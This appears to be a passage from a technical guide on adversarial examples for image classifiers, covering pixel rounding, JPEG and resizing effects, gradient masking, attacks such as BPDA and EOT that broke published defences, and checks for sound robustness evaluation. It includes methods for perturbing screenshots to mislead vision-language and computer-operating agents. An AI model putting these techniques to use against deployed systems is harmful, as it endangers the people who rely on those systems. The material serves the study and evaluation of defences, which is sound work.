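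The untargeted average is about 0.025, far below the threshold, and in this model rounding sets over 99% of the changes to zero. For random targets, the average is about 0.22, and rounding removes about 70% of the changes but enlarges most of the others to a full level. The perturbation ends up slightly longer and points in a different direction. Real perturbations aren't random, so these percentages are only a guide. But a minimum-norm perturbation is barely strong enough to change the classification, so losing even a little of its effect can make the attack fail.

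Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with their default settings and rounded the results. For 14 of the tools, some attacks that had succeeded failed after rounding, and for eight, more than half did. The table shows four attacks on ImageNet, each with 100 images.

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
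| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different models, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks. The basic iterative method lost nothing because it moves in whole levels. It can lose that protection in Foolbox, which by default then searches along the line back to the original image and leaves values between levels.

Bonnet and colleagues checked 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two major computer-vision conferences in 2019. In 88% of them, the attacks produced arrays of real numbers that no image file could store exactly. The researchers say a defence could block most of these attacks by checking whether the input consists of whole-number pixel levels.

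### Repairing the damage, or avoiding it

Carlini and Wagner repaired the problem after the attack. They rounded each pixel value to the nearest level and, if the model no longer gave the target answer, changed one value at a time until it did. This greedy search never failed in their experiments, and their reported success rates include rounding. The 10% in Bu's test therefore probably comes from rounding without this repair.

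Bonnet and colleagues instead choose between rounding up and rounding down for each value. Ordinary rounding turns a change of +0.4 into 0, but rounding it up to +1 may be better if the model is very sensitive to that value. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the method uses the model's gradient to choose.

An attack can also round during the search, as the quantised version of DDN does after every step. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of rounding in their own minimum-norm attack, which first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it towards the original image. All three succeeded on every ImageNet image they attacked, but at very different distances from the originals.

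| When the attack rounds | Mean L2 size, 20 steps | Mean L2 size, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adjusted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Rounding at every step lets the next step correct for what the last rounding changed. The adjustment rescales a step so that the perturbation has the intended length after rounding, and it lengthens very short steps that rounding would otherwise cancel. Running five times as many steps hardly helped when the attack rounded only at the end.

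With this adjustment and 100 steps, the attack needed smaller perturbations on ImageNet than DDN (0.43) or Carlini-Wagner (1.70). Carlini-Wagner's 100 steps were split between five values of c, far fewer than it normally uses. On CIFAR-10, DDN needed smaller perturbations than the attack (0.21 against 0.30).

### What happens when someone saves or resizes the image?

PNG files store whole-number pixel values exactly, so rounding is the only loss. JPEG compression also changes the values. It divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the strength of each pattern with limited precision, usually with the least precision for the fine ones. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next consists mostly of fine patterns. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that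 compression often reversed the effect of small one-step perturbations but not of larger ones.

*MissClick* (2026) attacked two vision-language models that take a screenshot and return the coordinates of where to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 75.07% to below 21% on one model and from 72.93% to below 17% on the other. Both operations also reduced accuracy on unaltered screenshots.

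Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), shrinking images to 90% of their size cut an attack's success rate on the vision-language model Qwen-VL from 92% to 10%. Adding random noise instead, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 grey levels), left it at 91%.

The searches that produced these perturbations did not account for the processing. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested the effect of including it. The paper attacked an AI agent that operates a computer, using an L∞ budget of 8/255 and saving the images as 8-bit PNG files. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time. Including an approximation of JPEG in the search raised success under real compression to 41.3%.

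*DRIFT* (2026) found a similar recovery for an adversarial patch, a small area of the image that an attack can alter much more strongly. The patch disrupted a model that controls a robot. JPEG compression largely blocked the patch on three of four sets of tasks, but only at a quality of about 50 to 60 or lower. At quality 50, including JPEG in the search raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression.

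A perturbation can also survive JPEG compression if its patterns are coarser. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) adds perturbations to personal photographs to hinder their use in training deepfake generators, and concentrates these perturbations in low and middle frequencies. In its example image, the perturbation kept its structure at JPEG qualities of 75 and 50.

Compressing an image before the attack does not give this protection. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) perturbed images after compressing them and found considerably lower accuracy than under ordinary attacks with a similar average pixel difference. A test of JPEG as a defence therefore has to compress the image after the attack.

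### Can people see the change?

The L∞ and L2 norms don't measure how many values change or where. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 can be a single visible dot or a change of about 2.3 levels in every colour value, which is hard to see. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a perturbation with the same norm changes each value by only a quarter of a level, so L2 norms are a poor guide to relative visibility when images have different dimensions.

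Carlini and Wagner compared their images by eye. On MNIST, the changes from the L0 attack, which alters as few pixels as possible, were noticeable, while nearly all the L2 changes and most of the L∞ changes were not. On CIFAR-10, they could not distinguish any of the L2 or L∞ images from the originals.

They also report changing an ImageNet classification by altering only the lowest bit of each value, a one-level change that is impossible to see. They claim this works for any target class, but their targeted attacks needed changes larger than one level on average. The mean L∞ change was 0.004 (one level) for untargeted attacks, 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class.

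Automatic image-quality scores are also inconclusive evidence of how visible a perturbation is, because an attack can change the score directly. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) used PGD against VMAF, a score designed to predict how people rate video quality. Changing pixels by one grey level raised the score by up to 10 points, although the change was hardly perceptible. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* found the same weakness in LPIPS, a learned distance. The lower LPIPS distances that Shirian and colleagues measured for capped L1 attacks are therefore only indirect evidence that the caps make perturbations harder to see.

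Human tests are more direct, but the result depends on what people are asked. Sharif and colleagues asked people to name what an image showed, but someone can name the object correctly and still plainly see noise in the image. To measure visibility, an experimenter would have to show people the original and altered images and ask whether they can tell them apart.

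## Why does hiding the gradient not stop these attacks?

An adversarial input exists if some perturbation in the allowed set makes the model give a wrong answer. The gradient is just one way to search for such a perturbation, so a defence can make the gradient useless for that search without removing any adversarial inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking.

### Same answers, different gradient

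Suppose three models each classify an image from one pixel, whose original value is 0.55. The budget is 0.2, so an attack may change the pixel to any value x from 0.35 to 0.75. In the smooth model, the correct class leads by 7 − 10x logits. The staircase model uses the same formula but first rounds x to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. In the robust model, the lead is 4.25 − 5x.

| Pixel value | Smooth model's lead | Staircase model's lead | Robust model's lead |
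|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (original) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope at these points | −10 | 0 | −5 |

PGD fools the smooth model by raising the pixel above 0.7. On the staircase model the gradient is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. But both models are wrong for every value above 0.7, so they have the same adversarial inputs. The robust model has a usable gradient, which PGD can follow to 0.75 without finding an error, because the model makes no errors in that range.

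An attacker could break the staircase model by testing the two ends of the range or by using the smooth model's gradient. Real images have thousands of coordinates, so testing random points rarely works. Most methods for defeating masking therefore give the attacker some other way to find the right direction.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation worked almost entirely by masking the gradient. It changes the softmax function by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before exponentiating. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image, then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

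Because training divided the logits by T, the network learned to make them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a network distilled at T = 100.

Suppose an ordinary network produces logits of 3, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 300, 100 and 0, and the second probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the gradient is also zero. The largest logit is still the largest after scaling, so the network's predictions don't change.

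The original tests of distillation found that it cut attack success from about 95% to 0.5%. The attacks failed for different reasons:

- L-BFGS and DeepFool received a gradient of zero and couldn't move. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T or used the margin loss.
- One version of the saliency map attack already used logits, but it treated a change in any logit as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target class by 10 if the same pixel raised a hopelessly unlikely class by 15. Larger logits made this flaw worse.
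- The one-step sign attack also received a zero gradient, but dividing the logits by T did not rescue it. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks use the margin loss on logits, and they succeeded on every image under L0, L2 and L∞. Earlier attacks became steadily less successful as the distillation temperature rose. With the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the mean distance to an adversarial example.

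Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness, which fits their MNIST results but slightly understates the effect on CIFAR-10. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the mean L∞ distance from 0.013 to 0.023, so retraining may have moved some decision boundaries farther away. The mean L∞ distance is still below the usual budget of 0.031.

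Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradient. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on the distilled one. All of the examples fooled the distilled network once the attack's confidence setting, κ, reached 40, while a κ of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

### Shattered gradients and a stand-in

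*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient. It identifies three types of masking and develops attack techniques to overcome each one.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Many such defences process the image with a function g before passing it to a classifier f. The attack runs the real defence to get the model's output, but replaces g with the identity function, whose derivative is 1, when computing the gradient. The attacker can do this because g should leave an ordinary image almost unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

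This stand-in restores the slope of −10 on the staircase model. PGD then moves the pixel from 0.55 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and finds the error.

Some defences, such as thermometer encoding, need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, where the k-th digit is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that is zero up to k/10 and then rises linearly with the value. (Their formula rounds the ramp down to recover the digits, but it has to round up, because rounding down would make them all zero.) The defence had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack at an L∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it.

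BPDA often needs more steps because its gradients are slightly wrong. It uses the real defence to compute the output and the stand-in only to compute the gradient. Using the stand-in for both was much less effective against thermometer encoding and didn't work at all against PixelDefend, another defence.

A stand-in can also be too inaccurate to test a defence properly. Purification defences run an image through many rounds of cleaning before classifying it, and computing the exact gradient through all the rounds takes a lot of memory. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), approximate gradients can point an attack in the wrong direction and make these defences look stronger than they are. The paper's attack computes the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Software errors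 can also mislead an attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work showing that code for purification with diffusion models, which clean an image by removing noise in stages, returned incorrect gradients.

### Random gradients and averaging

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time they run, so the gradient depends on the random draw. Suppose five draws give gradients of +3, −2, +4, −1 and +1 for the same pixel. An attack that uses a single draw has a two in five chance of moving the pixel the wrong way, but the average is +1, which has the right sign. Computing this average at every step is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

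Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Another defence randomly resized ImageNet photographs and added a black border. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible, but an attack that drew new resizings at each step reduced accuracy to zero.

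Randomness also makes it harder to say what counts as an adversarial input, because the model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Athalye and colleagues checked that their results held when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks* saves the finished images and tests them again, because stopping at the first wrong answer can overstate an attack's success.

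### Vanishing and exploding gradients

If a defence runs an optimisation loop or repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input, the full computation is like an extremely deep network. Its gradient is a product of many factors, so it can become too small or too large to be useful. For example, 50 factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and 50 factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵.

The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by changing variables. Suppose the defence g replaces each image with a similar one from a restricted set, such as the images that a generator network can produce. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images in that set. Because the image is already in the set, g leaves it unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z) and the attacker can optimise z without differentiating through g. Carlini and Wagner's tanh is the same kind of change of variables.

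Getting around a hidden gradient may take further work in practice. Defense-GAN classifies the closest image its generator can produce instead of the original input. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged and misclassify. But Defense-GAN searches for the closest image by gradient descent and doesn't always find it, so it altered some of these images and removed the adversarial effect. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

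### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
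| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
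| Adversarial training with PGD | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences because their budgets differ. For example, cascade adversarial training was tested with half the L∞ budget used for PGD training. Both defences without obfuscated gradients use adversarial training, which changes the model's answers within the allowed set. Tramèr and colleagues later examined thirteen more defences with the same outcome, according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for systems that retrieve documents.

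### Masking that a model learns in training

Adversarial training can itself produce masking if it uses a weak attack, such as the one-step sign attack, which a developer might choose to save time. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a model trained this way on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 suddenly lost accuracy against ten-step PGD around the thirteenth pass through the training data, while its accuracy against the one-step attack suddenly rose. The model had learned to resist little besides the attack it was trained on, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

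A one-step attack tests only one point per image. If the loss along the direction of its step peaks at a change of 4 grey levels and is low again at 8, a single step of 8 misses the peak, while PGD can stop on it. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that collapsed models have sharp peaks of this kind.

An earlier remedy added random noise of up to ε to each pixel, ran the one-step attack from that point and clipped the result to the norm ball. This worked at moderate budgets, but when de Jorge and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy against PGD at 8/255 fell from 46% to zero.

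They blame clipping. With ε = 8, noise of +6 and a step of +8 give +14, which is clipped to +8, so the attack contributes only 2 of its 8 levels. When the noise is spread evenly between −ε and ε and the step has size ε, clipping removes a quarter of the step on average. If the noise range is twice as wide, clipping removes half. The training images then look more like images with random noise than like adversarial examples.

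Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image, not as part of the attack. It adds noise of up to 2ε, takes the full step of ε, and doesn't clip the result to the ε-ball around the original image. This avoided collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, although a few settings needed more noise or a smaller step. The trained models were at least as robust as those from the best earlier one-step method, and training took a third of the time. Attacks used to evaluate the models still have to stay within ε.

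Both changes seem to matter. Longer steps without noise always led to collapse. With noise of ε and no clip, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that training with noise of ε and no clip collapsed in one of three runs. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise kept the loss surface smooth, but they leave a full explanation of why it helps to later work.

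The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 6/255, robust accuracy fell to 0.08% with one-step training without noise, compared with 16.5% for the earlier remedy and 17.1% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training with ten-step PGD still produced more robust models than any one-step method at large budgets, though each attack took ten times as long.

Masking can also arise without any attempt to defend against adversarial examples. Differentially private training limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the weight updates, so that the model reveals less about its training data. An earlier study reported that it could also improve robustness. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, reproduced the effect with one small MNIST network. With strong noise and a loose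 limit on each example's influence, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. A second network trained in the same way showed no plateau. They also used the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original using only the model's predictions. They concluded that the private models were no more robust than ordinary ones.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

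A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines several sources of masking. It makes copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and attaches a classifier to each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the classifiers' logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. The output for each class is its third-highest value across the layers.

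The defence seemed promising because its gradients were easy to interpret. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as often happens with robust models. The defence also did well against AutoAttack. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, using only known methods, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The next table gives the accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255. Each row that starts with a plus sign adds to the attack above it.

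| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + build the examples on a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + margin loss, more averaging and other settings | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single improvement to the attack came from replacing CrossMax with an ordinary average while searching for adversarial images, then testing those images on the full defence. They fooled it more often than images made by attacking it directly, so CrossMax obstructed the search more than it protected the model. The sample is small, and results varied by about 2 percentage points between runs, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger.

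The first version of this evaluation enforced the norm bound incorrectly. Each stage of the attack measured ε from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, which is the same mistake as clipping each step instead of the total change. The total change could therefore reach k times 8/255 after k stages, and the perturbations were ten times too large. The defence's lead author found the bug. In the corrected PGD attack, one program saves the perturbed images and a separate one checks them against the original data and the unmodified defence.

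### Tropical layers

A tropical layer is a final layer that measures how far an image's features are from a reference point for each class. The distance is the largest coordinate of their difference minus the smallest. If the difference is (3, 1, −2), the distance is 3 − (−2) = 5. The model chooses the class with the smallest distance.

An earlier paper found that networks with this layer resist the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this resistance to the gradient. In the example, the gradient is +1 for the first coordinate, zero for the second and −1 for the third. Comparing two classes involves at most four coordinates. A step that improves those four can make others worse, so the search keeps going back and forth, much as it does when an attack directly penalises the L∞ norm.

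The remedy also resembles the threshold in Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack. The altered attack counts every coordinate that exceeds a threshold, not only the largest, and treats the smallest coordinates the same way. It was run from ten random starting points. The table gives success rates on MNIST for two small networks.

| Attack | Modified LeNet5, tropical | LeNet5, tropical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 42% | 61% |
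| Altered gradient | 63% | 72% |
| Ordinary gradient, ten starts | 59% | 73% |
| Altered gradient, ten starts | 87% | 98% |

With an ordinary final layer, the attack succeeded on 97% of images from one starting point and on all of them from ten. Since the attack has no limit on perturbation size, a 42% success rate reflects the weakness of the search more than the robustness of the network.

The tropical layer may still provide a little robustness. On the modified network, the mean L2 distance in the strongest attacks was 1.59 with the layer and 1.25 without it. On LeNet5, it was 1.26 with the layer and 0.94 without it. But a better attack might reduce these gaps, and the averages leave out the images on which the attack failed.

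### Training by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. The network picks a class, at random half of the time, and receives a reward if the class is correct. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, with ordinary supervised training for comparison.

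| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Images built on a supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| After all four attacks in AutoAttack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

(Zou and colleagues attribute the last row to Square Attack alone. But the scores never rise from one attack to the next and are identical for two of them, which suggests that they are AutoAttack's running totals.)

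The apparent gain of 51 points nearly disappears under every other attack. The L2 budget of 7 is fourteen times the usual one and allows an average change of about 32 grey levels per colour value, so 56% accuracy should already have raised doubts. An attacker also does better by ignoring the target's own gradient. In the transfer test, the target's accuracy was 48.8% on images built on a network trained by reinforcement learning and 8.3% on images built on a supervised network.

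This is because successive gradients pointed in similar directions during PGD on the supervised network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but on the other network the similarity fell as low as −0.2, so one step partly undid the previous one. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not remove the adversarial regions.

Reinforcement learning improved robustness more when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy under the full AutoAttack suite was 32.4%, compared with 19.6% for supervised adversarial training. Accuracy was also higher on adversarial images built using an ordinary supervised network (30.9% against 9.5%). Building those images doesn't require the target's gradient, so masking alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, the reinforcement-learning models trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100. The adversarial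 training also used a weak one-step attack, and nobody designed an attack specifically for the combined defence.

Another recent defence failed against an attack with a different loss. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a method that strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under Auto-PGD with a loss based on logit differences. On EfficientNet-B0, its accuracy under this attack was 0.20%. Adding a term to stabilise the logits raised this to 28.4% but lowered accuracy against attacks that use cross-entropy.

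Defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model, have the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that simple changes to the attack let it recover substantially more private information from models whose defences alter the gradient.

### Does masking at least raise the attacker's costs?

A defender could reply that making adversarial inputs harder to find still has some value, because real attackers have limited skill, time and access. Zou and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say attacks fail "within practical iteration budgets".

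Masking does make some attacks require more computation. The final PGD attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each, so it could need 40,000 gradients per image. That is far more than an ordinary PGD run needs, but less than the full Carlini-Wagner search took on undefended MNIST models. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is right for claims of robustness within a norm ball, which concern whether adversarial inputs exist, but it doesn't settle whether a delay is useful in practice.

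Defenders have a better chance against an attacker who can only send queries. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing an image slightly and comparing the model's scores, but each comparison requires queries, and a service can charge for them or block a suspicious account. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that shifts the returned scores so that the estimated direction is consistently wrong. Because the shift is fixed, averaging doesn't remove it as it would random noise. The defence reportedly held up against the stronger of two adaptive attacks, one that averages repeated outputs and one that tries to learn the defence's pattern.

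Both of those attacks still optimise the altered scores. The boundary attack needs only the predicted class, and a transfer attack needs no queries to the target until the images are finished. Against the network trained by reinforcement learning, transfer took fewer resources and was far more effective than attacking the network directly. But transfer requires a good substitute, and Zou and colleagues gave theirs the same architecture and training data as the target. An attacker without that information would probably do worse, so masking may still delay someone who has neither a good substitute nor many queries. A defender who relies on this delay should report how many queries an attack needs rather than a robust accuracy.

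Masking can also make the defender's own training less effective. Thermometer encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the model never learned to resist stronger attacks.

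## How can an evaluator tell a robust model from a failed attack?

When an attack fails on an image, either the allowed set contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one, and the output looks the same either way. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator first checks that the attack ran within the intended limits, then looks for results that a working attack could not produce.

### Errors in the bounds

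Some bugs make a robust model look vulnerable. After such a bug spoiled their first evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", Zhang and colleagues used a separate program to check the saved images. Such a program should check that every pixel value is valid and that no perturbation exceeds ε in the chosen norm.

The check belongs after rounding, because rounding can push a perturbation over the bound. Some papers write the usual L∞ bound of 8/255 as 0.031, which is 7.905 grey levels. If a pixel changes by that full amount, rounding makes the change 8 levels, or 0.0314, which exceeds the bound.

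The two budgets differ by about 1%, which can still matter in a close ranking. *Initial Query* includes an older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, in which one model is marked as using 0.031. Its robust accuracy is 59.64%, and the models just above and below it have 59.66% and 59.53%.

The same program can report the fraction of the budget that each perturbation used, ‖δ‖/ε. This is most informative for images on which the attack failed. If those perturbations reach only half of ε, the steps were probably too small or too few. If they are exactly zero, the attack probably never received a gradient. Full use of the budget doesn't show that the attack ran properly, because the perturbation can still point in the wrong direction.

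### Pixel units and normalised inputs

A budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks take normalised inputs, for which the code subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10's red channel is about 0.247, so the budget for that channel becomes (8/255)/0.247, or about 0.127.

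An evaluator who applies ε = 0.031 directly to normalised inputs lets the attack change each pixel by only about 2 grey levels, a quarter of the intended limit, so the model looks more robust than it is. Entering ε = 8 for images scaled from 0 to 1 is the opposite mistake and removes the norm bound.

Clipping normalised inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 damages the image. Valid red values run from about −1.99 to 2.06 after normalisation, so the clip raises every original red value below 0.491 to 0.491 and lowers every one above 0.738 to 0.738. Black becomes mid-grey, a change nearly 16 times the budget. The model may then make errors because of this damage, and the evaluator would count them as successful attacks.

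The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. This also avoids a projection error under L2. Each channel has its own standard deviation, so normalising the images before the attack stretches the norm ball into an ellipsoid, and rescaling the perturbation no longer projects it correctly.

### A clip inside the model

If a model first clips every pixel value to between 0.1 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.92 reaches the rest of the network as 0.9 and its gradient is zero, as with Carlini and Wagner's clip inside the loss. A sign step then doesn't move the pixel, even though lowering it by 8/255, to about 0.889, would change the network's input. The same problem arises if the attack relies on the model's own clip to enforce the pixel range and a random start puts a white pixel at 1.02.

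An evaluator can detect this kind of failure by counting the gradient coordinates that are exactly zero. Croce and Hein found that almost all of the coordinates were zero on one CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits. If clipping causes the zeros, BPDA restores the gradient.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking an undefended model with the same preprocessing. If the attack fails there too, the preprocessing is probably obstructing it, since that model has no defence to make it robust.

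### Results that a working attack should produce

Athalye et al. list five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini et al. and Boenisch et al. give longer lists. The table presents the main signs as checks.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Success reaches 100% without a norm bound | The attack could turn the image into one from another class |
| Success rises with ε | A larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one |
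| Success rises with the number of steps, then levels off | A longer run can keep the best result of a shorter one |
| Iterative attacks do at least as well as one-step attacks | An iterative attack could begin with the same single step |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack |
| Random sampling finds no examples that the gradient attack missed | A useful gradient should guide the search better than chance |

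The clearest check is to remove the norm bound, because adversarial examples then certainly exist and an attack that can't find them has failed. Some finite budgets are nearly as decisive. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that budget. On MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar digit with another label is below 9, so a claim of robustness at larger distances can't be right.

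In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several of these checks on 25 CIFAR-10 models. The next table gives the accuracy of four of these models. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at random nearby points.

| Model | No attack | One step, 8/255 | One step, 16/255 | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
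| Trained with PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained with one step at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping in training | 93.0% | 54.0% | 39.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The model trained with a one-step attack at 16/255 was more accurate under that attack than without it, and its accuracy rose further as the budget increased. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

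The failed attack on adversarial interpolation, a published defence, was harder to detect. White-box PGD and black-box SPSA gave almost the same accuracy, so comparing them revealed very little. Changing the perturbation budget was more informative. Doubling ε lowered accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points, and even with no bound on the perturbation, PGD failed on 4% of images. The samples were small, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39.0%, so PGD had almost certainly missed many adversarial examples.

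Carlini and colleagues suggest choosing a number of steps that can be doubled without changing the success rate. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A success rate that levels off below 100% can still mean that the search is stuck, as in Boenisch's privately trained network.

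Averages can hide a failed attack, so it is better to compare attacks image by image. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks 30, including 15 that the gradient attack did not break. The averages look normal because the gradient attack has the higher success rate, but it missed adversarial examples for those 15 images. The evaluator should investigate them and report a robust accuracy of 45%, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

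If a defence is randomised, an evaluator can also fix the random draw and run an ordinary attack. The attack should succeed if the robustness comes from the randomness. If it still fails, the attack probably has some other fault.

### Plotting the loss

Loss curves can show why an attack failed. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss for a single image at each iteration. The loss should move mostly in the intended direction. If it jumps back and forth, a smaller step size may help.

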